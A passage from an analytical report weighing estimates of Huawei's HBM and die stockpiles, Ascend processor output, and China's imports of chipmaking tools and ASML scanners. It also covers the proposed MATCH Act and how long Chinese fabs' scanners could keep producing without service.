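| TSMC-made dies | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
| All of China's stored HBM | 13 million stacks | 1.63 million | 1.30 million |
| Huawei's assumed share of the HBM | 10.4 million stacks | 1.30 million | 1.04 million |

On these assumptions, Huawei would run out of HBM slightly before it ran out of TSMC's dies. If it had received all 13 million stacks, the dies would have run out first. But SMIC was making more dies, whereas no Chinese company could yet supply HBM in large quantities, so memory was the scarcer part either way. Beijing's requests in trade talks are consistent with this. Patel and colleagues report that it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

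Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all of the 2024 processors were 910Bs, the two years' output would have needed about 2.5 million dies and 9.8 million HBM stacks, allowing for packaging losses. TSMC's dies alone could have met the need for dies. Huawei's share of the HBM would have fallen to about 600,000 stacks by the end of 2025, which fits the SemiAnalysis forecast that China would run short of HBM by then.

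Epoch AI reaches a different result from the same 13 million stacks. It counts only 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs against Huawei's stock:

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stock | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stored memory in 2025. That would mean Huawei began 2026 with about 4.3 million stacks.

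Much of the difference comes from how the two estimates treat the 910Bs made in 2024. Epoch assumes that Huawei made most of them with memory from outside the 13 million, while the calculation based on SemiAnalysis's output figures assumes that all of them used memory from that stock. The result also depends heavily on Huawei's share of the HBM, which nobody outside China knows. If Huawei received 70 percent, Epoch's method would leave enough for only 150,000 910Cs before counting any smuggled memory, and at 90 percent it would leave enough for 410,000.

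If Epoch is right, a lack of HBM didn't strictly limit Huawei's output in 2025. Huawei may have been saving memory for 2026, or something else, such as packaging, may have limited production. Patel and colleagues say HBM was the limit, and calculate that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year if it had had enough.

### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI processors that year. SemiAnalysis estimated four times as many, and Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure far too low.

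| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 processors | n/a |
| Bloomberg, cited by Particle News | about 300,000 910Cs | about 600,000 910Cs |
| JP Morgan | 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies | 800,000 to 850,000 Chinese-made dies |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 processors | about 300,000 without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 processors | 1.5 million processors |

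The JP Morgan figures in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cover dies from Chinese fabs but exclude those Huawei had stored from TSMC, so they are easier to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figures than they appear. Huawei needed about 1.8 million dies for the 805,000 processors in SemiAnalysis's estimate. If Chinese fabs supplied 600,000, the other 1.2 million could have come from TSMC's 2.9 million dies.

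Kessler may similarly have meant only what Huawei could make without its stockpile. Making 200,000 910Cs takes about 500,000 dies, not far below JP Morgan's estimate for Chinese fabs. If that is what he meant, he may have been roughly right, but his number badly understated how many processors Chinese customers would receive.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs to about 600,000 in 2026. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's 653,000. Both figures count finished 910Cs, so the gap is not due to a difference in what they count. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI agree closely on total output in 2025, but they start from the same number of HBM stacks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would be.

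Notebookcheck gave another estimate for 2026 of about a million 910Cs, with supplies of both HBM and dies limiting production. Epoch's higher total includes newer models, and half of its processors use no HBM.

### What remains of the HBM and what CXMT supplies

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign HBM during 2026. It estimates that Huawei had 4.3 million stacks in January, which would have lasted until August at about 600,000 a month, the rate implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies an earlier date, the end of 2025. By December 2026 the stock is therefore probably gone or nearly gone, though nobody outside Huawei has counted it. Huawei has little reason to save what is left, because its newest HBM processor, the Ascend 950DT, needs stacks of at least 24 gigabytes and the stored ones hold 16.

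Epoch divides Huawei's expected output for 2026 by the source of the memory:

| Processor | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stored Samsung HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the kind of memory used in HBM, and XMC is a much smaller producer. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch's figure of 240,000 processors is close to that, but Huawei's newer 950DT needs only four stacks, fewer than the 910C, so those processors contain fewer than a million stacks in total. CXMT therefore seems to have supplied less HBM than SemiAnalysis expected.

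Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. On Epoch's figures, total output nearly doubles, but the number with HBM falls slightly, from 800,000 to 750,000. The prediction was wrong mainly because SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei used slower memory in the 950PR, which has half the memory speed of the 910C. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a request, reading the user's text, which needs more calculation and less memory speed than writing the answer.

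The smuggled share is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch inferred it from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue and an assumed price, and calls the result speculative. SemiAnalysis thought in September 2025 that this trade had stopped, but didn't rule out others.

To estimate how many Ascend processors Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026, Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch assumes that the increase is gradual and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor. Together, these assumptions reduce its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Most of the HBM from wafers that CXMT starts in the second half of 2026 will go into processors that Huawei finishes in 2027.

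## Machine buying in 2025 and 2026 and the count of scanners

CXMT can make more HBM only if it has the machines. In early 2026, it and the flash memory maker YMTC were each starting their largest expansion yet. SMIC, Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei also planned to add a great deal of capacity for advanced chips, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Chinese firms imported machines heavily in 2025. Their purchases from ASML fell sharply in the first half of 2026, although they could still buy most of the same scanners under Dutch licences.

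### American machines from Singapore and Malaysia

In 2025 China imported more chipmaking equipment from Singapore and Malaysia each than from the United States. The 2025 figures are from Nikkei Asia, based on Chinese customs data, and the 2024 figures are calculated from Nikkei Asia's growth rates.

| Shipped from | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion | up more than 17% |
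| Malaysia | less than $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | more than doubled |
| United States | about $3.0 billion | about $2 billion | down more than 34% |
| All three | about $9.6 billion | about $11.1 billion | up about 15% |

Direct American shipments to China fell by a third in a year, to their lowest level since 2017. The drop is not a reliable measure of how much Chinese business US toolmakers lost, because they had been moving production to Southeast Asia. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Nikkei Asia that Lam Research was building large factories in Malaysia, and that Applied Materials and KLA made machines in Singapore.

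Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. That is more than nine times the value of direct American shipments and about $8 billion more than all the shipments in the table. Servicing must explain part of the difference, and the companies also ship from other countries.

A new factory in Malaysia can therefore double China's imports from there without any Chinese firm buying more. To detect stockpiling, an analyst has to add the countries' figures together or use the toolmakers' accounts. Combining different analysts' series is also risky. Nikkei Asia reported a record $5.7 billion in imports from Singapore, but David and Stewart counted $6.9 billion for 2023, so Nikkei Asia's figure must cover fewer kinds of goods.

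Japan and the Netherlands remained the largest sources, with more than $42 billion and $35 billion of shipments between 2020 and 2025. Chinese toolmakers were growing quickly. Naura, the largest, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan ($4 billion) in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers were "still buying aggressively" abroad because imported machines often worked better.

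### ASML's sales in China

ASML's sales to China fell much less in 2025 than China's share of its sales did. The 33 percent figure below comes from WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) and the 29.1 percent figure from Nikkei Asia. The euro figures for 2025 are calculated from those shares and ASML's worldwide revenue of €32.7 billion, of which €24.5 billion came from systems.

| ASML | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
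| China's share of system sales | 41% | 33% |
| System sales to China | about €8.9 billion | about €8.1 billion |
| China's share of total revenue | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Total revenue from China | €10.2 billion | about €9.5 billion |

ASML's system sales to China fell by about 9 percent. If its worldwide system sales had stayed at their 2024 level, China's share would have fallen from 41 to 37 percent. It fell to 33 percent, so about half of the drop came from growth in sales to other countries.

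The fall in China's share in 2026 was different because Chinese customers must have taken fewer machines, however strong demand was elsewhere. China reportedly accounted for 19 percent of ASML's system sales in the first quarter and 14 percent in the second. In an average quarter of 2025, ASML sold about €2 billion of systems to China. To sell that much at a 14 percent share, it would have needed more than €14 billion of system sales in one quarter, well over half its total for all of 2025.

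China should account for roughly 20 percent of ASML's revenue in 2026, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). If total revenue stayed at its 2025 level, revenue from China would be about €6.5 billion, almost a third less than in 2025. Total revenue would have to grow by 45 percent for revenue from China to stay level.

A 20 percent share for the year is hard to reconcile with 19 and 14 percent in the first two quarters, especially as China's share of total revenue has been lower than its share of system sales. Either deliveries recovered in the second half, or the 20 percent is an older forecast that news reports kept repeating. A late recovery could mean that Chinese firms were again buying ahead of a ban.

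### The count of 343 scanners

In September 2026 the Centre for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), which wants a complete ban on sales of immersion scanners to China, published an estimate of how many the country already had. It put the number that Chinese-owned fabs had acquired by early 2026 at about 343. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported that 270 of them could make 7nm processors without EUV. WinFuture gives the numbers by model:

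| ASML model | Scanners |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 |
| NXT:2050i | 22 |
| NXT:2000i | 6 |
| Other immersion scanners | about 45 |
| Total | about 343 |

The 270 are thus all NXT:1980is. The 28 newer machines are more precise and can make 7nm chips too, so the number with that ability should be nearer 300. (WinFuture gives 296 for the three models, but its own figures add up to 298.)

An NXT:1980i can print features of about 38nm in one exposure. For a 7nm chip, a fab has to print some layers in several exposures (multipatterning), which must be aligned accurately. The Dutch export rule covers scanners that can align a layer with their own earlier work to within 2.40nm. WinFuture gives the NXT:1980i's accuracy as 2.5nm, but that figure is for layers printed on two different scanners, which are harder to align, so it doesn't show that the machine falls outside the rule.

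A scanner that can make 7nm chips may never be used for them, because memory makers and fabs that make 28nm chips for cars and appliances use the same model. The figure of 270 therefore measures what Chinese fabs could attempt and is weak evidence of how many 7nm chips they make. CTS is concerned that firms will later move machines they bought for simpler work to advanced production lines.

#### When the scanners arrived

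CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i immersion scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total. These purchases make up more than half of the immersion scanners delivered to China since 2012. No more than about 164 can have arrived from 2012 through 2023.

Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to send an NXT:1980i scanner to any fab in China. If CTS is right, the Dutch government approved the export of about 89 of them in 2025. The licence requirement was already in force, so the buyers weren't rushing to beat it. They may still have feared a later ban, but the government knew about the risk of stockpiling when it approved the exports.

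#### How reliable the count is

ASML publishes its sales by country and the number of immersion scanners it sells worldwide, but not how many of each model went to China. CTS therefore had to estimate this, and WinFuture notes that the estimate can't be confirmed from ASML's accounts.

The count of scanners looks plausible. CTS's figures imply a price of about €65 million per NXT:1980i. The €11.6 billion would be about two thirds of ASML's €17 billion of system sales to China in 2024 and 2025, leaving more than €5 billion for dry scanners and other machines. The count also fits the data ASML gave congressional investigators for *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Those data show that most of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 went to China. These checks wouldn't reveal an error of ten or twenty machines, but they would probably reveal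 an error of a hundred.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that there are 350 scanners worth over $25 billion. This is close to CTS's number but was published two months later, so it may not be independent. *Lithography War* also describes the machines as in operation, but CTS counted deliveries going back to 2012, and WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the more capable models still run.

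### Three years of machines at CXMT and YMTC

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that CXMT and YMTC had enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* (Rahmoune, 2026) also described their stock as massive. If the report is right, the firms hold machines they don't yet need, which makes this a stockpile in the strict sense.

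Scanners don't run out as chips do, so the three years here must mean something like this:

years of expansion = machines not yet installed ÷ machines the firm plans to install each year

A memory maker that has 45 scanners in storage and installs 15 a year has three years' supply. If it doubles its pace to take advantage of a shortage, the same scanners last 18 months. CXMT and YMTC were both speeding up in 2026 because the AI boom had made memory scarce, so an estimate based on their earlier plans would overstate how long their stored scanners will last.

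CTS's figures allow a rough estimate of the largest stock the two firms could have. If they bought half of the 179 NXT:1980is delivered in 2024 and 2025 and installed none of them, they would have about 90 in storage, enough to add 30 a year for three years. The real number must be lower unless they bought more than half, because both companies were opening new production lines in those years.

A chipmaker needs other machines besides scanners to expand. YMTC makes flash memory by stacking cells in more than a hundred layers, which depends heavily on machines that deposit films and etch deep holes through them. American companies lead in several of these types of machine, and YMTC has been unable to buy their machines freely since October 2022. Even with three years' supply of scanners, it could still have to wait for Japanese or Chinese machines for the other steps.

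Nobody has published a count of scanners in storage, and the evidence that some are in storage is mostly indirect. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM said Chinese customers were struggling to absorb their purchases. One executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese firms were taking consumable parts from some machines to repair others. That suggests some machines were idle, but also that spare parts were short, which would make a large stock of scanners less useful.

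### Why ASML's Chinese sales fell in 2026

A firm that has stockpiled machines should be able to keep expanding while buying fewer, which is roughly what happened in early 2026. CXMT and YMTC were building faster than ever while ASML's deliveries to China dropped, even though scanners were still available. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* noted in June that Dutch rules still allowed China to import a version of the NXT:1980i. This is probably the best evidence so far that Chinese fabs had bought ahead of their needs, and it doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

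Tighter licensing is a weaker explanation for the fall in sales. The NXT:1980i already required a licence throughout 2025, when ASML delivered almost as many as in 2024. The Dutch government could have started refusing more applications in 2026 without changing its rules, and outsiders would have seen only the fall in sales. But this seems unlikely, because Dutch ministers spent much of that year defending ASML's right to sell in China.

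Some of the fall may have come from the old backlog running out. Tom's Hardware reported that ASML was still delivering scanners that Chinese foundries had ordered before the licensing rules tightened. ASML had told investors that it expected its total sales in 2026 to hold steady even as shipments to China declined. Because the company foresaw the decline, a sudden change in licensing is an even less likely cause.

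From 2025, demand elsewhere may have affected Chinese purchases in a different way, because memory makers in other countries were also expanding and ASML can build only a limited number of scanners. But if those companies took scanners that Chinese firms wanted, ASML should have a growing backlog of Chinese orders, and its expectation that sales to China will decline suggests that it does not.

Chinese-made scanners can't explain the fall either. James (2026) reported in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* that Chinese toolmakers have started mass-producing immersion scanners for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, but will deliver only about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even the 2027 figure is less than a quarter of the number of NXT:1980i scanners that China imported in 2025.

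### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end these sales. It would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted in the statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill's targets include SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC.

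The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the US government would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. It used the same rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Unlike with existing controls, Congress would write the ban into law, so the Commerce Department could not suspend it in a trade deal the way it suspended its rule on affiliates of listed firms.

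Eleven House members from both parties introduced U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. Four senators, including Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, introduced U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a full replacement text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and advanced the House bill.

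Most bills that pass a committee go no further, so supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. In July they moved to attach three export-control measures to it (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

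Congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include the MATCH Act in the defence bill, but both chambers must still pass the final text and the president must sign it.

How to treat machines already in China has been one of the main points of dispute. According to @lithos_graphein, the Senate's defence bill in November included both a ban on selling immersion scanners and a cutoff of their servicing. The reported December agreement would instead make companies ask for US permission to service restricted machines. That could leave the existing scanners almost unaffected or have nearly the same effect as a cutoff, depending on how freely officials granted permission.

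### The case for ending sales now

The House Select Committee on the CCP complains that current rules on particular companies let other Chinese firms buy the same DUV scanners. Supporters of a ban on sales to the whole country argue that it would remove the need to guess which fab will end up using a machine.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that the scanners already matter for AI. It forecast that China's several hundred DUV machines would print millions of advanced dies for Huawei's AI processors in 2026, and it recommended restricting upgrades as well as new purchases. Huawei's shortage of HBM has kept its output of finished processors much lower than the forecast number of dies.

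The timing of purchases is a stronger argument for acting soon. By CTS's figures, a complete ban at the end of 2023 would have left Chinese fabs with about 164 immersion scanners instead of 343. Another year of imports at the 2025 rate would increase the present number by a quarter. The argument is somewhat weaker if Chinese firms are now buying fewer scanners, because a ban in 2027 would then block fewer of them.

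Supporters also think China can't soon replace what it would lose. The think tank CNAS (2025) pointed out that new lithography machines take years to become commercially viable and are hard for chipmakers to introduce into production. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools China can't make its own chips and probably won't be able to for years (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

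### Objections from ASML and the Dutch government

ASML calls the bill a bad idea and says a blockade would speed up China's development of its own machines, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has a financial interest in opposing the bill, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which cites the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad.

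Naura's growth partly supports ASML's argument, since Chinese toolmakers have grown fastest in the years when American machines became harder to buy. But China was already spending heavily on its own scanners while ASML's were still available, and the first Chinese scanners are now going to customers. A ban wouldn't create China's scanner programme, but it would give Chinese fabs more reason to accept inferior machines.

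The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what a Dutch company may sell. Its ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short period by June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the US bill could end ASML's business in China, Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

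Prime Minister Rob Jetten has since called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Faisal. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) reports that he repeated his criticism in Paris beside French President Emmanuel Macron. By 4 December he had announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

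The American side answers the complaint about sovereignty by arguing that if allies don't match US controls, American companies lose sales while their Chinese customers carry on. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese suppliers can replace many of the American parts that Chinese toolmakers can no longer buy. This is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't show that forcing allies to accept them will work.

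### An engineer's case against the bill

@lithos_graphein also wants to keep China from making advanced scanners but thinks the MATCH Act would help it make them. The engineer argues that fabs design their processes around ASML's machines, so its presence in Chinese fabs makes it hard for a rival to get in, even with good technology. The engineer says Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs. The engineer concludes that selling China some scanners keeps Chinese toolmakers out of the country's fabs.

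If ASML had to abandon its machines, Chinese firms would be free to service them and take them apart. They could also collect the scanners' operating data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and its customers can't see. A Chinese toolmaker with access to hundreds of working scanners could learn a great deal that it can't learn from one machine in a laboratory.

The argument about data is more persuasive than the one about the market. Chinese fabs have had ASML scanners since at least 2012, so engineers could already have studied the hardware. A complete withdrawal of service, though, would give them a new reason and more freedom to collect the data. But if James is right that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are taking Chinese scanners in 2026, ASML's continued sales haven't kept a local rival out of the market. Those fabs may only be testing the machines, and it will take a year or two to see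 whether they use them for ordinary production.

Much of this objection is to ending service, not sales. Congress could ban sales of new scanners and let ASML keep maintaining the old ones. That would avoid handing over the fleet, but it would also leave the stockpile fully useful.

### Whether the bill encourages stockpiling

Chinese chipmakers have had eight months' notice of the MATCH Act, longer than they had before any of the Japanese or Dutch rules of 2023. If the final law keeps the 150-day period for allies and passes at the end of December, Dutch scanners could remain on sale under the existing rules until late May 2027. A chipmaker that wants more of them therefore has a strong reason to ask for early delivery.

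Chinese firms have shown little sign of rushing to buy machines so far. The reported Chinese share of ASML's system sales fell from 19 to 14 percent in the quarter when lawmakers introduced the bill. But deliveries lag orders. If ASML still needed 18 months to fill an order, as Kleinhans estimated in 2023, a scanner ordered in April 2026 would arrive in October 2027, months after a ban could take effect. Chinese firms could get machines sooner only if they had already ordered them or if another customer gave up its place, and in either case they would need a Dutch licence.

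Spare parts are much easier to buy early than scanners because they are smaller and cheaper. A firm that already has more machines than it can install also has better reason to spend its money on parts than on more machines.

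## How long the stocked machines can keep producing

A scanner can print wafers for decades if its maker maintains it. ASML promises support through 2035 and beyond for its PAS 5500 machines, a family it was already selling in the 1990s. The immersion scanners in Chinese fabs are younger, so age alone is unlikely to stop them soon. Their output depends much more on whether ASML and its suppliers keep sending engineers and parts, which the MATCH Act could prevent.

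### What a scanner needs

An immersion scanner uses an excimer laser, which sends electric pulses through a gas to produce ultraviolet light. The pulses gradually wear out the gas chamber and the mirrors around it, so laser makers state the life of a part in pulses. Cymer, a laser maker that ASML owns, used to service its immersion lasers every 30 billion pulses, which busy fabs reached in seven or eight months. That is about 4 billion pulses a month, and the last column of the table applies this rate to other parts.

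| Part or task | Interval in pulses | Time in a busy fab |
|---|---|---|
| Gas refill, older Cymer lasers | 100 million | less than a day |
| Gas refill, later Cymer lasers | 2 billion | about two weeks |
| Mirrors, older Gigaphoton laser | 12 billion | 3 months |
| Chambers, older Gigaphoton laser | 20 to 30 billion | 5 to 7.5 months |
| Chamber, newer Gigaphoton laser | 70 billion | about 17 months |
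| Line narrowing module, newer Gigaphoton laser | 110 billion | just over 2 years |

Gigaphoton is Cymer's Japanese rival. The line narrowing module keeps the laser's light close to a single wavelength so that the lens can focus it. The gas intervals come from Silicon Semiconductor, and those for the older Gigaphoton laser come from Thomasnet. The technical paper *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* gives the newer ones. Cymer has also extended its lasers' service interval, first to 40 billion pulses, and its 2020 model can run for a year between scheduled services, according to *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020).

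Few companies make these parts. Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American firm Coherent hold more than 80 percent of the market for this kind of laser, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The German company Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection lenses since 1983. A lens should last far longer than a laser chamber, but a fab that damages a lens can't order a replacement from anyone else.

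A scanner also has sensors that measure the wafer's position, and software that uses the readings to correct small errors. Engineers have to recalibrate the machine regularly, because misaligning a chip's layers by a few nanometres can ruin it. A fab can partly make up for poor calibration. A ChinaTalk article on lithography describes three ways to improve alignment: limiting which machines a wafer passes through, measuring more wafers, and stripping off and reprinting a bad layer. All three take time or add expense, so a scanner that drifts out of calibration will probably lose output well before it stops.

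According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' fabs to maintain and calibrate machines and replace parts. ASML says it also stores spare parts near the fabs and meets more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours. A fab has little reason to keep many spares of its own unless it expects to lose this service.

### How many wafers the scanners can print

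A simple formula gives the output of a group of scanners:

wafers a month = scanners × wafers an hour × hours in the month × uptime ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

Uptime here means the share of all hours in which a scanner is printing wafers for sale. Multipatterning lowers output because each extra exposure takes scanner time. The first 7nm chips, which TSMC made without EUV, needed three or four passes for a few critical layers.

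The best published count for a 7nm chip covers only the layers from the transistors up to the second layer of wiring. These take about 19 multipatterning masks, compared with about 10 for a similar process with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the wiring layers above them also need immersion scanners, so a total of 30 exposures is a reasonable assumption, with 19 as a minimum.

ASML's newest immersion scanners can print 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Most of those in China are older and slower, and every fab loses time to test wafers and small batches, so the calculation assumes 200 an hour. At 80 percent uptime in a 30-day month, 20 scanners could then print:

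20 × 200 × 720 × 0.8 ÷ 30 = 76,800 wafers a month

The table shows how the result changes with uptime and the number of exposures.

| Uptime | 19 exposures | 30 exposures | 40 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 121,000 | 76,800 | 57,600 |
| 60% | 91,000 | 57,600 | 43,200 |
| 40% | 61,000 | 38,400 | 28,800 |
| 20% | 30,000 | 19,200 | 14,400 |

These results suggest that China has many more scanners than it needs for 7nm chips. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. On the assumptions above, producing 80,000 wafers a month would take 21 scanners. With much more pessimistic assumptions (40 exposures, 150 wafers an hour and 60 percent uptime), it would take about 50, a sixth of the roughly 300 7nm-capable scanners in Chinese-owned fabs.

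Tom's Hardware expects the memory maker CXMT to start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020. Its newer memory also needs multipatterning. If each wafer takes 20 immersion exposures, which is only a guess, CXMT needs about 60 immersion scanners, three times as many as SMIC's 7nm lines need. A shortage of scanner time would therefore probably hurt memory production more than AI processor production.

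The formula counts printed wafers, and some of the chips on them don't work. A common simple model is:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area of the die)

SMIC's 7nm process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around twice the rate of TSMC's comparable processes, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in the same article. At that rate, 43 percent of large AI dies measuring 6 square centimetres would work. If poor maintenance doubled the defects, only 19 percent would. By comparison, a fall in uptime from 80 to 60 percent would cut output by a quarter, so lost precision could reduce output more than lost hours.

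### Other machines that could run short first

Every scanner needs a coater track, a machine that spreads photoresist on the wafer, bakes it and develops the pattern after exposure. Engineers match each track to its scanner. Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for tracks in 2022, while the Chinese maker Kingsemi has reached only 28nm. CXMT and YMTC reportedly have three years' supply of scanners, but they can use all of them only if they also have enough tracks.

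As Khan warned, fabs could run out of photoresist before any of their machines fail. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the kind that immersion scanners use, and a fab can't store a decade's supply because resist deteriorates with age. If Japan banned its sale to China, scanners would be idle more often even if they were in good working order.

Multipatterning also needs extra etching and deposition after the exposures, but Chinese toolmakers are stronger in those steps than in lithography. According to Tom's Hardware, they accounted for more than 40 percent of Chinese fabs' purchases of etching and deposition machines in 2025, compared with 25 percent for measuring machines and 18 percent for lithography machines. Most of the Chinese lithography machines were for older chips or packaging. Measuring machines look like the weakest point after lithography, especially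 since a fab with drifting scanners needs to measure more.

For AI processors, memory is already a tighter limit than scanners, because Huawei has probably used up most of its stored HBM.

### If only new sales stop

A ban only on new scanners would barely affect existing output, since ASML could still service the machines it had sold. CXMT and YMTC could keep expanding for about three years if the report of their stockpile is right. After that, they would need Chinese scanners or more output from the scanners they had. ASML could do little to increase that output because, according to Fudzilla, it isn't allowed to raise a machine's speed by more than 1 percent.

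The capacity formula suggests that China can expand 7nm production without better domestic scanners or more imports, contrary to what AI Futures Project argues. At 30 exposures per wafer, going from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month takes about five more scanners, and SMIC could move that many from its older lines. It would lose some production of cheaper chips, and it would still need the other machines for a 7nm line. A ban on new sales would eventually force Chinese chipmakers to choose between products, but it probably wouldn't stop growth in advanced chip production by 2027.

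### If service and parts stop too

The effect of losing service is much harder to predict. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the affected machines would be unusable within a year. That estimate could be based on the laser service intervals. If a fab had no spare parts and ran its scanners at full speed, most lasers would be due for service within about a year. A laser may keep working past its due date, though usually less well, and any spare parts would extend its life further.

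A fab can also make its scanners' lasers last longer by printing fewer wafers. The main parts of a laser wear with each pulse, so a scanner that prints half as many wafers should need replacement laser parts about half as often. The fab would lose output at once but keep some production going for longer. Huawei made its stock of phone processors last in much the same way, by selling fewer phones.

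ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop producing. Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's service engineers in China are Chinese, and some work for local subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, the fabs could hire these engineers, though some specialised repairs need engineers from the Netherlands. Getting parts would be the greater problem. It is unclear under the bill whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers for scanners that ASML may no longer service. If they could, a ban on ASML's service would have a much smaller effect.

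Other analysts expect a slow decline or a ceiling on output. According to *Can the MATCH Act trap China’s semiconductor ambitions?*, the brokerage Bernstein thinks a maintenance freeze would effectively cap China's advanced capacity. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or service would reduce capacity at CXMT and YMTC and raise memory prices. TrendForce expects fabs to store more parts and turn to outside repair firms, but thinks those firms would struggle with ASML's precision parts and software.

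The engineer @lithos_graphein expects the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna to take over any scanners that ASML abandons. The engineer assumes Aishengna could keep a good number of them running, which conflicts with the forecast that they would all fail within a year.

Output seems more likely to fall gradually than to stop suddenly. Simple repairs would continue, but each failure of a rare part would put another scanner out of use. Existing controls cause a mild version of this problem. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, said that the company could service most machines in China but couldn't use export-controlled American spare parts.

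### Fabs that have already lost service

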